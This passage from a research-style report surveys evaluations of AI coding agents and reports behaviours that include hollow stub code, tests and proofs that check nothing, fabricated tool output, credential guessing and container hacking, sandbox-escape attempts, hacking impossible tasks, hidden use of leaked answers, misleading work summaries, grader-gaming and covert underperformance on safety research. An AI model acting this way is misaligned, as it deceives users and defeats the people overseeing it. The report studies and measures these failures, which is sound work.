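The share of functions that were stubs rose only slightly, from 27.8% to 28.5%. It varied a lot by model, and under the secure prompt OpenCoder left about half of its functions as stubs.

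A program sorted the functions using simple rules. It counted a function as a stub in any of these cases:

- The body was empty, which was true of 18.2% of all functions.
- The body only printed something, declared variables or returned a constant.
- The code contained placeholder wording such as "TODO" or "simulate".

Another 17.3% of functions had a few statements but no branches or loops. The researchers called these "minimal" and did not count them as stubs. The program classified the rest as containing logic.

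These rules count too many functions as stubs. Two people independently labelled 100 functions, of which the program had classed 60 as stubs. One person accepted 43 as stubs, and the second accepted 57. A function that reports a version number, for example, may only be meant to return a constant. The rules can also miss stubs, because a function full of branches counts as logic even if it does nothing useful.

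A stub rate measures how often this form of hollow code occurs, but not whether it misled anyone. Anyone who opens the file can see an empty function body or a comment such as "in a real implementation", but a user who only runs the program may never find out. The study had no users, so it could not measure how many would have noticed.

### Checks that appear only in the reasoning

Mahmud and colleagues also compared each model's reasoning with its code. One of the Qwen models had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. Its reasoning described parsing the page, scanning it for harmful content and using libraries such as `libxml2`. The code was a few comments followed by `return true`, so the function would approve every page.

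For each function that had a body, the researchers searched the reasoning for words such as "validate", "verify" and "ensure". They then searched the code for common forms of check, such as a test for an empty value, a comparison of sizes or a statement that raises an error. Among functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, 66.5% had no recognisable check under the general prompt, compared with 50.1% under the secure prompt.

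The secure prompt improved the code somewhat. Across all the functions in this comparison, the share with a recognisable check rose from 22.9% to 39.2%. But the prompt also increased the talk about checks, so a user still could not rely on the reasoning.

A keyword test is a rough way to measure this. It can miss a check that the model wrote in an unusual form or in a separate function. It can also count the wrong check, as when the model's reasoning includes a plan to verify a password but the code only tests whether a list is empty. Words such as "ensure" do not always refer to a check. The researchers did not verify this measure by hand, so "about half" is a reasonable summary and the decimal places mean little.

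The researchers removed many of the stubs by sending compiler errors back to the models and asking again for any function that was missing or had no body. After two rounds with three of the models, the share of stubs and missing functions fell from 28.1% to 16.5% under the general prompt and from 29.3% to 18.0% under the secure prompt. However, more than 80% of the sections still failed to compile or contained a stub.

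### Stronger agents

Stub rates for laptop-sized models are weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial coding agents. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* tested agents based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and two open models, and its classification includes a label for stubs. But it is a poor source for a stub rate because the researchers kept only agent code that passed the project's existing tests, which most stubs would have failed.

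The code that passed had subtler problems. The researchers removed function bodies from real projects and had an agent write new ones. They then gave an agent a further task that built on either the agent's version or the original human one. In one project, the human version of a function returned zero to report a failure, while the agent's version printed certain errors and continued. In a safety tool, continuing after an error could mean failing open, as the shutdown guard did.

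Such differences in handling errors and bad input helped predict which version would cause trouble later. Among follow-on tasks that succeeded on only one version, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed this kind of behaviour.

### Tests that pass on broken code

Tests should catch stubs, but coding agents often write the tests too. A test runs code and compares the result with the expected one, and each comparison is called an assertion. A test with no assertions passes as long as nothing crashes, and one whose only assertion is `assert True` passes whatever the code does. *ProgramBench* (2026) lists these among the signs of a test that would accept a trivially wrong program. It also lists tests that suppress errors and tests that write their own expected answer before comparing against it.

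Researchers can expose a weak test by breaking the code on purpose and running the test again. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes email. When the researchers replaced the function's body with `return 0`, all three of the test's assertions still passed. The test used messages the program had already seen, so the correct result was to do nothing and return 0. Testing a safety monitor only on harmless input has the same weakness, because a monitor that does nothing would pass.

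The researchers repeatedly found that agents among the top models wrote tests that covered a lot of code but had weak assertions. The agents also rarely tested what a function should *not* do.

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) examined tests that agents wrote for open-source projects. Of the assertions in these tests, 14.63% were weak, checking only that something existed, was true or had the right type. The researchers' program did not recognise the form of 11.58% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.46% of those written by humans. Some of the unrecognised assertions were misspelled or did not exist in the standard libraries, but others were a project's own, so 11.58% is not the rate at which agents invent assertions. The study concludes that agents are not dramatically worse than humans at writing strong assertions.

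Replacing parts of a program with stand-ins, known as mocks, can also weaken a test. Mocks are useful for avoiding real effects, such as charging a credit card during a test. But if a test of a shutdown tool uses a mock agent, it may show only that the tool sent a command, not that a real agent would stop. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests.

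*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write mocks and the assertions that go with them, using 165 tasks from real projects. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a payment program that should try again if the bank's server does not respond. In the test, a mock bank fails once and then approves the payment. A faulty version of the program sends a third approval request after the payment has gone through. A test that checks only for a successful payment passes both the correct and the faulty version, so the test has to count the requests to find the fault.

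Coding agents wrote mock-based tests that were more likely to run than tests from the same kinds of models without tools. The agents' tests were no better at reproducing the intended behaviour or finding faults, and giving the agents more time did not fix this. An agent that can run its tests will naturally correct the ones that crash, but it sees no error when a test passes without checking much.

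### Proofs that prove very little

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than testing. The programmer writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must do. A program called a verifier then checks a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every allowed input. A specification usually includes a postcondition, a condition that must be true when a function finishes. If the postcondition is missing or too weak, the verifier can accept code that does the wrong thing.

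*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system for writing verified code in the language Dafny and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had confirmed some basic properties, such as that the code would eventually finish, but not that it gave the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification, though this test is strict because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to anything else.

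Of all the programs, 92.6% passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so the missing postconditions do not mean that the code did not work. The word "verified", however, overstated what the system delivered. Vempaty and colleagues blame this on the way people report such results. They suspect that the model left out postconditions because it was copying the example in the prompt, which had none.

A postcondition can be too weak to rule out wrong answers. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. The researchers' system accepts code only if at least one of its postconditions refers to the specification, yet on two Rust benchmarks, 11.48% and 14.82% of the programs it fully verified failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause,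 although errors in translating the code or in the tests could account for some of the failures.

When a system requires a specification, weak ones seem to be more common than completely empty ones. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a small model trained to write Dafny. It classed 60 of the specifications as too weak and four as trivial. The verifier could not prove the other 51.

A model that writes a specification for existing code may copy the code's mistakes into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found relatively few specifications that let incorrect code pass, but in more than half of them, the faulty code had misled the model about what the program should do. For GPT-5.5, the share was 81.82%. If an assistant wrote both a broken access check and its specification, a proof might show only that the check matched a specification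 with the same mistake.

Some proofs assume their conclusion. Verus, a verifier for Rust, has an `assume` command that tells it to accept a statement without proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model's proof for a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model put the statement it had to prove inside `assume`, so Verus accepted the proof. The researchers call this a common pattern of cheating, and they catch it by searching for assumptions not in the original program.

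Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, because anything follows from a contradiction, and they are harder to see. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a program that checks mathematical proofs for this by replacing the statement to be proved with an arbitrary one and rerunning the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the statement. The researchers added the check after finding two contradictory assumptions in a formal version of a known result about Fresnel integrals. An earlier review had translated that version back into ordinary mathematics and judged it faithful.

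## Tests in which a needed part is missing or impossible

Some tasks have no correct answer, such as a security review of a file that never arrived. Researchers test how models handle such tasks by removing something the model needs or by asking for something impossible. The model may invent the missing part, look for a way around it or tell the user. These tests differ from counts of invented names, where a correct name usually exists.

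### Missing tools and missing files

Anthropic releases each Claude model with a system card, a document that reports how the model performed in safety and capability tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes two tests of 500 prompts each.

In one test, the prompt asks the model to run code, read a file, use a shell command or query a database, but the model has no tool to do it. An honest answer tells the user that the tool is missing and, where useful, suggests what the user could run instead. Anthropic counts an answer as a fabrication if it makes up the tool's output and leads the user to believe the tool ran. In the other test, the prompt refers to something that isn't there, such as a file nobody attached, a template slot nobody filled in or an earlier conversation that never happened. An honest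 answer asks the user for the missing material.

Fabricated output can be harder to catch than code that looks complete but does not work. A model asked to run a vulnerability scanner it cannot access might report a scan with no findings, leaving the user with no code to inspect.

The table gives the share of prompts on which each model avoided fabrication.

| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing reference |
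|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, yet it fabricated on about 65 of the 500 tool prompts, compared with about 25 for Opus 4.8. On missing references, it fabricated on about 90, compared with about 45 for Opus 4.8. These gaps of eight and nine percentage points are too large to dismiss as chance. With 500 prompts, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance, so Mythos 5 was not clearly better or worse than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview at reporting that it lacked a tool.

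Anthropic wanted a hard test for later models, so it built the unavailable-tool set from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had fabricated. These rates therefore don't measure how often the models fabricate in ordinary use, where requests are probably easier. The selection also makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it is. Suppose two models each fabricate on 5% of all prompts, but on different ones. In a test built only from the first model's failures, the first would fabricate on nearly every prompt and the second on almost none. Some of the apparent progress since Opus 4.6 may come from how the prompts were selected.

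Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's lower scores to a greater readiness to attempt an answer. The same tendency helped it on factual questions, where it gave more correct answers than any earlier Claude model on three of four benchmarks. Opus 4.8 had improved mainly by declining to answer when unsure. Anthropic scores these factual benchmarks by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones and giving zero for declined questions, so guessing raises the expected score whenever a guess is more likely to be right than wrong. But a guess about the contents of a missing file has almost no chance of being right.

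This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Mythos Preview had the worst score of the four on missing tools but the best on missing references, which a general readiness to guess should also have lowered.

### Asking whether something exists

In another of Anthropic's tests, the model answers two questions about something that does not exist, one direct ("Does X exist?") and one indirect ("How is X usually applied?"). It gets credit only if it rejects the premise both times. Opus 4.8 did best, followed by Mythos 5. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 scored lower.

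Anthropic considers a model dishonest if it rejects a false premise only when asked about it directly, because otherwise it goes along with something it knows to be false. That may be too harsh if an indirect question never prompts the model to consider whether the thing being asked about exists, though the user gets the same bad answer either way.

Spracklen and colleagues found a similar pattern with package names, which models can often recognize as invented when asked, even if they invented the names themselves. Programmers usually make requests that assume the package exists, such as asking an assistant to check messages with `agent_truth_monitor`. Anthropic's test covers factual knowledge rather than packages, but both results suggest that an assistant should ask itself whether the package exists before it writes any code.

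### The exact command for an unfamiliar tool

A command-line tool is a program that people run by typing its name and options. In one test, Anthropic asks its models for the exact command to use with a tool they did not see in training. In one version of the test, the model cannot look the tool up, so the right answer is that it doesn't know. Mythos 5 gave that answer in every case.

This perfect score is surprising given the model's 87% on unavailable tools. One likely reason is that the unavailable-tool prompts had already fooled an earlier model. Asking for an exact command also draws attention to whether the model knows it, while asking the model to run a database query assumes that it can. A model may therefore admit in one conversation that it doesn't know a scanner's options, yet pretend in another to have run the scanner.

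Anthropic calls the command-line test and its other tests of diligence relatively simple "toy" evaluations. The tests are short, and the company expects these failures mostly in long sessions, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how a coding agent behaves after hours of work.

### What the newer system cards measure

It is hard to tell from later cards whether Mythos 5's successors have improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has sections on overconfidence and on flawed results but none on missing context. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. The model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims.

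Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes none of the missing-context, false-premise or command-line tests in its honesty section. The nearest measure comes from an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which one model probes the model under study and another scores its behaviour. One score covers "input hallucination" (making up or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages), which Mythos 5.1 did significantly less than earlier models.

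The improvement is encouraging, but the audit cannot replace the missing tests. Its scores are averages over a wide range of scenarios, and in many of them the model has everything it needs. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

Mythos 5.1 also declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, yet it made up fewer inputs. This is another reason to doubt that readiness to answer fully explains the fabrications, and it suggests that developers can reduce fabrication without making a model decline more questions.

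### Working around the gap

A model that doesn't invent the missing part may still try to work around it without asking. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that a small fraction of the training tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no username or password. Training rewarded the model for guessing common ones, such as "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases, the model tried to bypass the login by creating new API keys, which are codes that give a program access to a service.

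Anthropic then tested its models on other tasks that required a login but supplied no credentials. Every production Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every run. In around 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also attempted more serious hacks of the container, the isolated computer environment where it worked.

These tasks were impossible only because the login was missing from the environment. Somebody could have supplied the password, so the right response was to ask for it. The training tasks rewarded guessing instead, because a model that guessed correctly could finish, while one that reported the problem could not. Anthropic's follow-up audit found that about half of its computer-use training environments encouraged hacking or left an easy way to do it. The company temporarily removed them from future training runs and added tasks that discourage hacking.

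*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models impossible programming tasks, in which the tests contradicted the written specification. For example, the specification might describe a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires the result for 2 and 3 to be 6. No program can satisfy both, so a pass is evidence that the model cheated by ignoring the specification, perhaps by adding a special case for 2 and 3. A safety tool written with such special cases might recognise the one sample attack in its tests and miss every other attack.

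Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems. *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rate at which models "hacked" these problems, or tried to get credit without solving them as intended.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that discourages hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |

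All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per rate. If so, the two models differed by three attempts under the ordinary prompt, which is too few to show that one was better. The instruction against hacking appears to help, though Mythos Preview still hacked in a fifth of cases. It worked better on tasks where the models used a computer through its graphical interface. With the instruction, Mythos Preview hacked 3.8% of those tasks and Opus 4.6 hacked 31.6%.

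A model can have a low hacking rate without telling the user about the problem, because it may give up without explanation or write code that fails the tests. For someone about to rely on a safety tool, the more useful figure would be how often the model reported that the task was impossible.

In its September card, Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its automated audit. When a task was impossible within the model's sandbox (its isolated test environment), models sometimes looked for a way out. Mythos 5.1 tried this about as often as Opus 5 and much less often than Mythos 5, and the attempts in the audit failed. The November card for the 5.2 models has a section on impossible tasks, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

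### Staying within scope

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a test of whether models exceed their permissions when they are stuck. Each model is given a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task with an authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The results table labels the test a honeypot, a decoy placed where an intruder might attack it.

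The 48% figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, the extra protections OpenAI puts around the model for customers, so it is better evidence of the model's own tendencies than of what customers would have seen. The 0% is a large improvement, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. If there were 100 runs, for instance, a model with a true violation rate of 3% would still produce no violations about one time in 20.

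OpenAI also tested what happens when Auto-review, a safeguard for its Codex coding agent, refuses to approve an action. Astra never tried to get around a refusal, even when the researchers had made Auto-review easy to evade and the task could not be completed otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the company's circumvention benchmark was already low, at 0.29%.

Neither result shows that Astra tells the user when it cannot do a task, since a model can respect every limit and still fill the gap with a stub. A third OpenAI test is more relevant because it measures how often a model misrepresents its capabilities or what it has access to. OpenAI reports that Astra did so about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, with rates of 4.2% and 12.2% on its internal hallucination benchmark. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's missing-tool rates because the companies used different prompts.

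### When the user supplies the broken part

Sometimes the user mentions a component that doesn't exist, perhaps one they got from a colleague, an old tutorial or another assistant. The model then has to correct the user as well as avoid making something up. A 2024 study of the libraries in ChatGPT's code found that users had named 33% of the libraries that failed. Libraries can fail for reasons other than not existing, and ChatGPT has changed a lot since then, but the figure shows that a model cannot prevent every such failure just by inventing fewer libraries. In the earlier `@secure-io/sanitize` example, the question included the nonexistent package, and MiniMax-M3 treated it as real.

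The second version of Anthropic's command-line test measures this kind of endorsement. The user quotes a teammate's subtly wrong example of a command, and the model has tools to check it. Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on a quality scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation before running a correct command, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the command as given and correct itself afterwards.

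Running a command to see whether it works is reasonable if the command only lists files, but a bad idea if it might delete backups or turn off a firewall. The method also relies on a visible sign of failure. If a wrong option makes a scanner skip most files and report no problems, there may be nothing to prompt a correction.

Models can do better when they can work out the right answer themselves. Anthropic gave its models science and mathematics problems in which the user proposed a wrong answer and sometimes pressed the model to accept it. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached the correct answer more often than any of the Opus models in the comparison. Mythos 5 was therefore better than Opus 4.8 at rejecting a user's wrong solution, although it was less careful about checking a user's wrong command. Reviewing a safety tool takes both abilities, because a model can work out that no function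 will correctly judge every program but has to look up whether a package exists.

### Flaws in existing code

In another test, Anthropic gave its models a small codebase and asked them to analyse a dataset with it. Either the data contained a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code mishandled some of the data, for example by replacing broken measurements with zero. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 identified the problem in every case but described it differently.

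In one example, a script recorded users with no stated age as being 0 years old. This affected 2 of the 42 users and lowered the average age from 37 to 35.24. The user had asked only to add the median. Opus 4.8 also corrected the average, told the user that this went slightly beyond the request, and explained how to undo it. Mythos 5 left the zeros in and included them in the median, calling this a "convention" of the existing script, but it warned that the zeros lowered both figures and offered a one-line fix.

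Anthropic prefers the more explicit report from Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's restraint has some merit, since people don't always want an assistant to change calculations they didn't ask about. The word "convention" is harder to defend. The shutdown guard described earlier returns "SAFE" after any error. A reviewer could accurately call this the guard's convention for handling errors, but the user could easily conclude that somebody had chosen it for a good reason. The user needs to know that the guard reports "SAFE" without checking anything.

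A reviewer can find some faults only by following the code from one file to another. Anthropic says Claude often takes shortcuts when asked about code, guessing what it does from variable names. To test this, the company asked questions that looked easy but required tracing function calls across several files. Mythos 5 got all but one right. The same skill would let a model find a permission check that the login page never calls, if the user's question leads it to look for one.

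A model may also endorse something it recognises as false because its instructions tell it to. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, called for a false claim, it more often complied if it judged the claim "low-harm". The examples were conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, which the model recognised as false in its written reasoning. A developer who wants an assistant to reassure customers about a broken monitor presents a very different case, so the result is a reason to test that case but does not predict what would happen.

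No published test appears to have a user give a model a safety tool that does not work and ask whether it is ready to use. The closest evidence on invented functions comes from an experiment by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, in which o3-mini read other models' programs and missed most of the invented functions. Those programs were written for general coding problems, o3-mini is now old, and the researchers did not present the code as a user's own work.

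A proper test would include working tools alongside hollow ones, because a model that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It would also check the reason for each rejection. A model might criticise the shutdown guard for its broad `except` clause and never mention that `stop_agent` is empty. The user could then fix the clause and still have no way to stop the agent.

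## Tests of what models report about unfinished work

An agent that leaves part of a job undone can still protect the user by telling them which part. Suppose someone asks for an access-control tool, and the agent writes the login and role check but leaves an empty function for revoking access. If its summary lists revocation as a feature, a dismissed employee's account may stay open.

Some tests measure this kind of disclosure directly. They start after the work has already gone wrong and check whether the model tells the user without being asked.

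### Code summary honesty

Anthropic has a test it calls "code summary honesty". As Anthropic describes it, the test works like this:

1. Researchers take transcripts from earlier training runs in which an agent's coding work went wrong. Some tests fail, a requested feature is missing, or the agent made a design decision without the user's approval.
2. They select transcripts in which the original model misled the user in its final summary, because these are more likely to tempt another model to do the same.
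3. They put a transcript into the context of the model under test, as if that model had done the work.
4. They add a message from the user asking for a status report or a description of the change for reviewers. The wording is either neutral or approving, as in "Looks like you did a great job!"
5. They count the answer as misleading if it does not tell the user about the failures.

The final message is a request for a summary only, so that the model does not go back and try to finish the task. The request is open-ended, so the model could give a plausible answer that covers only the parts that work.

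In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 failed to mention important failures in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. The company calls this a fivefold reduction, but the two rates differ by a factor of about 7.5, so one of the numbers may be wrong. Either way, the improvement is large, and Opus 4.8's improvement over Opus 4.7 was almost as large.

In June, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 slightly less forthcoming than Opus 4.8 but much more forthcoming than any other Claude model in the comparison. The company also wrote that previous models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, which cannot be true of Mythos Preview if its rate was 27.6%. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact rates. The statement may have referred to most earlier models, or Anthropic may have changed the transcripts since May.

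It is unclear whether the improvement has lasted, because Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have no code-summary section.

The 3.7% is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.8 misleads people in ordinary work. Anthropic chose transcripts that had already led one model to mislead its user, which makes the evaluation harder than everyday use. The transcripts are also shorter than those in which Anthropic has seen similar failures in practice, which makes the evaluation easier, because a model is less likely to lose track of a failed test in a short session. Anthropic expects the differences between models, but not necessarily the rates themselves, to carry over to real use.

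Another difficulty is that the model has to summarise work it did not do, and it might admit another model's mistakes more readily than its own. Anthropic tested a related question by having models score the behaviour of an agent that had sometimes misled its user or exceeded its permissions. The researchers told the models that the agent was either Claude or a different company's model. Opus 4.7 was up to 0.4 points more lenient towards "Claude" on a ten-point scale, while Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. In a later measurement by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by only 0.1 points. These effects are small, but scoring another agent's transcript is different from reporting on one's own work.

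Every transcript in the test contains a failure, so the test does not measure false alarms.

### Noticing a flaw and reporting the number anyway

Anthropic's planted-flaw test helps show whether a model that doesn't mention a problem missed it or noticed it and didn't report it. In the test, a small program mishandles some of the data it analyses. Anthropic found that when models failed, they had mostly noticed that the program's logic was questionable but reported its numbers anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this.

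Anthropic suggests that a model may not raise the problem because it is too focused on its task or because changing course would be inconvenient. Early versions of Claude often could not spot such problems. Newer versions can, so the company increasingly treats silence about them as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model is not acting as its developer and users intend.

Opus 4.8 was the first model to get a perfect score, meaning it never reported a false number. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in July, it identified the problem in every case, as Mythos 5 had earlier. The test therefore no longer distinguishes these models by whether they notice a flaw.

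They can still differ in what they do next. In the earlier example of missing ages recorded as 0, Opus 4.8 corrected the mistake, while Mythos 5 warned the user but kept the zeros as a "convention". Mythos 5 only partly met the standard in Anthropic's May card, under which the model should fix the flaw before it reports the number. Anthropic found this difference by reading transcripts and does not report how often each model used such language.

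A warning in a chat window is also easy to lose. If the user copies the average into a presentation, the audience sees a figure that includes the zeros but not the warning about them. The same flaw would be more serious in a security dashboard that recorded every crashed scan as "0 threats found", because people who never saw the chat would rely on the zero.

### False claims and omissions

A summary can mislead people by stating something false or by leaving something out. Developers seem to have made more progress on false statements.

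Anthropic ran an automated classifier over its models' training episodes to find final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The rates for other recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%.

These rates are far lower than the 3.7% from the code-summary test, but they measure something much narrower. The classifier covered successful episodes as well as failed ones, and Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases. It would probably not flag a report that never mentions an empty function, because the omission doesn't contradict anything.

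Anthropic's automated audit, which uses simulated sessions, scores several kinds of misleading behaviour separately. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim that a task was complete when it was not. It was broadly similar to recent models on most of the other measures, including leaving out facts that the user would clearly find important and failing to disclose its own bad or lazy behaviour. Users can therefore trust the model somewhat more when it says work is finished, but they have no more reason than before to assume that it has mentioned everything that is missing.

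*AgentSWE* (October 2026) gives another reason to treat claims of success and admissions of failure differently. All nine of the unsupported build reports in the study claimed that the work was complete. The study found nothing to contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure.

With only 21 such reports, the true error rate could be as high as about 13%. But the result makes sense, because an agent has little to gain by inventing a failure. Someone with limited time should check claims of completion first. The nine unsupported reports do not show how often such claims are wrong, since that also depends on how many claims of completion were right.

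### Shortcuts the user never hears about

Sometimes the code works, but the model used a method that the user would want to know about. Anthropic tested this with coding tasks whose solutions were in the model's working environment, such as in a newer release of the package or a reverted change. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 had lower rates, but the sample was too small to show a real difference. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 had higher rates.

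Copying an existing fix can be sensible, but the user needs to know that it was copied, because somebody may have reversed the original for a good reason. For example, if a firewall fix was reversed because it locked out the on-call engineers, copying it will lock them out again.

Opus 4.8 rarely hid failures in the code-summary test, but it was not clearly better than Mythos 5.1 on this one. A model that openly reports failed tests may be much less open about how it got the others to pass.

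In a related test, Anthropic had its models solve problems using the company's internal systems, with access permissions loose enough for the answers to leak. Only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 reported a leak without being instructed to. When instructed to report leaks, Mythos 5 still failed to do so in around 25% of the sessions in which it saw one. When a follow-up message asked the models directly, they admitted the leak in the vast majority of cases.

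The result is encouraging for users, who can ask a second question. It also means the model usually had the missing information when it wrote its first report.

Anthropic also tested instructions that described using leaked information as "cheating", comparing them with a neutral prompt and with the explicit request to report leaks. The "cheating" wording made all the Claude models less likely to mention that they had used leaked information. Developers who want candid reports therefore have some reason to avoid the word.

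### Doing less without saying so

All these tests assume that the model tried to do the work. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which describes a model that sometimes did less than it could.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as advancing AI capabilities, but only about 10% when it was described as safety research. It did not tell the user that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap.

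The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, and it grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It argues that the model would have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks.

Openly refusing is better than quietly leaving work unfinished, even for someone who thinks the model's doubts were mistaken. A user who knows the model refused can explain the purpose of the work, give it to a person or choose another model. Quietly unfinished work looks like ordinary difficulty, so the user has no reason to try any of these. Astra left about 84% of the items undone even when it had no apparent objection, so nobody could tell from a single unfinished safety project that the model had held back.

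A model's disclosure therefore has to include the reason it left work unfinished. If it stopped because it disapproved of the project, writing "I could not complete the remaining checks" is misleading.

OpenAI's finding also makes refusal rates harder to use as a measure of helpfulness. Anthropic counts how often its models refuse to write code for safety research, and it reported its lowest rate yet for Mythos 5. If a model can object by working badly instead of refusing, a low refusal rate may make it look more helpful than it is.

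Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines new models, give some reason for concern. In results that Anthropic published, the institute measured how often five Claude models partly refused to help with safety research. It also gave them transcripts in which the model was already undermining such research, to see whether they would continue.

| Model | Partly refused to help | Continued to undermine the research |
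|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 0.8% |
| Opus 5 | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 0.8% |

The two models that refused least were the most likely to continue undermining the work. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and the second test starts from misconduct the model did not choose. Opus 5 never undermined the research when the institute simply gave it the task. Still, anyone comparing models for safety work should ask both how often each model refuses and how often it continues undermining the work.

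### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may report its failures more carefully than it would for a customer. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activations. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

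The UK institute tested whether models could tell real sessions from artificial ones by showing them one of each and asking which was which. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. Unprompted, Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of the institute's sessions. The institute warns that this low figure is not very reassuring, because there is some evidence that models can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

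The code-summary test may be particularly easy to recognise, because its transcripts come from training runs rather than from customers' projects. If so, the published rates could be too favourable.

Thinking about a grader can also make a model less candid. Anthropic describes an early training version of Opus 4.8 that had to schedule a lesson to appear on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be wrong and considered how to satisfy the grader, rather than asking the user what to do. Anthropic was concerned that the model seemed to put the appearance of success above actual success, but saw no clear cases of such overt reasoning in the released version.

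Anthropic found a more troubling example while examining Opus 5. The model was auditing expenses and noticed that one receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. It planned in its written reasoning to include both charges and add a note about the overlap. At the same point, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words produced the phrases "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

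The translated phrases are only an interpretation of the activations, which Anthropic took from an early version of the model. But the text alone shows that the model identified the total as wrong, planned to tell the user, and then did not.

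## What coding agents claimed in real work sessions

Real work sessions largely avoid the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, because the developer wants a real project to work. Researchers have compared what agents told developers in these sessions with what the agents had done. A work report is an agent's account of what it did and what now works. A claim in the report is unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or do not support it.

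### Where the records come from

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of sessions that provides much of the evidence. Participating developers install a logging tool from Entire.io and publish the logs with their projects on GitHub. Each log contains the developer's messages and the agent's replies, commands and file edits. Researchers can therefore check a claim such as "all tests pass" against the output of the test command.

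The first version of *SWE-chat* reported 6,000 sessions, and the collection has since grown to almost 18,000. About 69% of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. The developers are early adopters who work on public projects and volunteered to share their logs, so the results may not hold for private companies.

### What developers complained about

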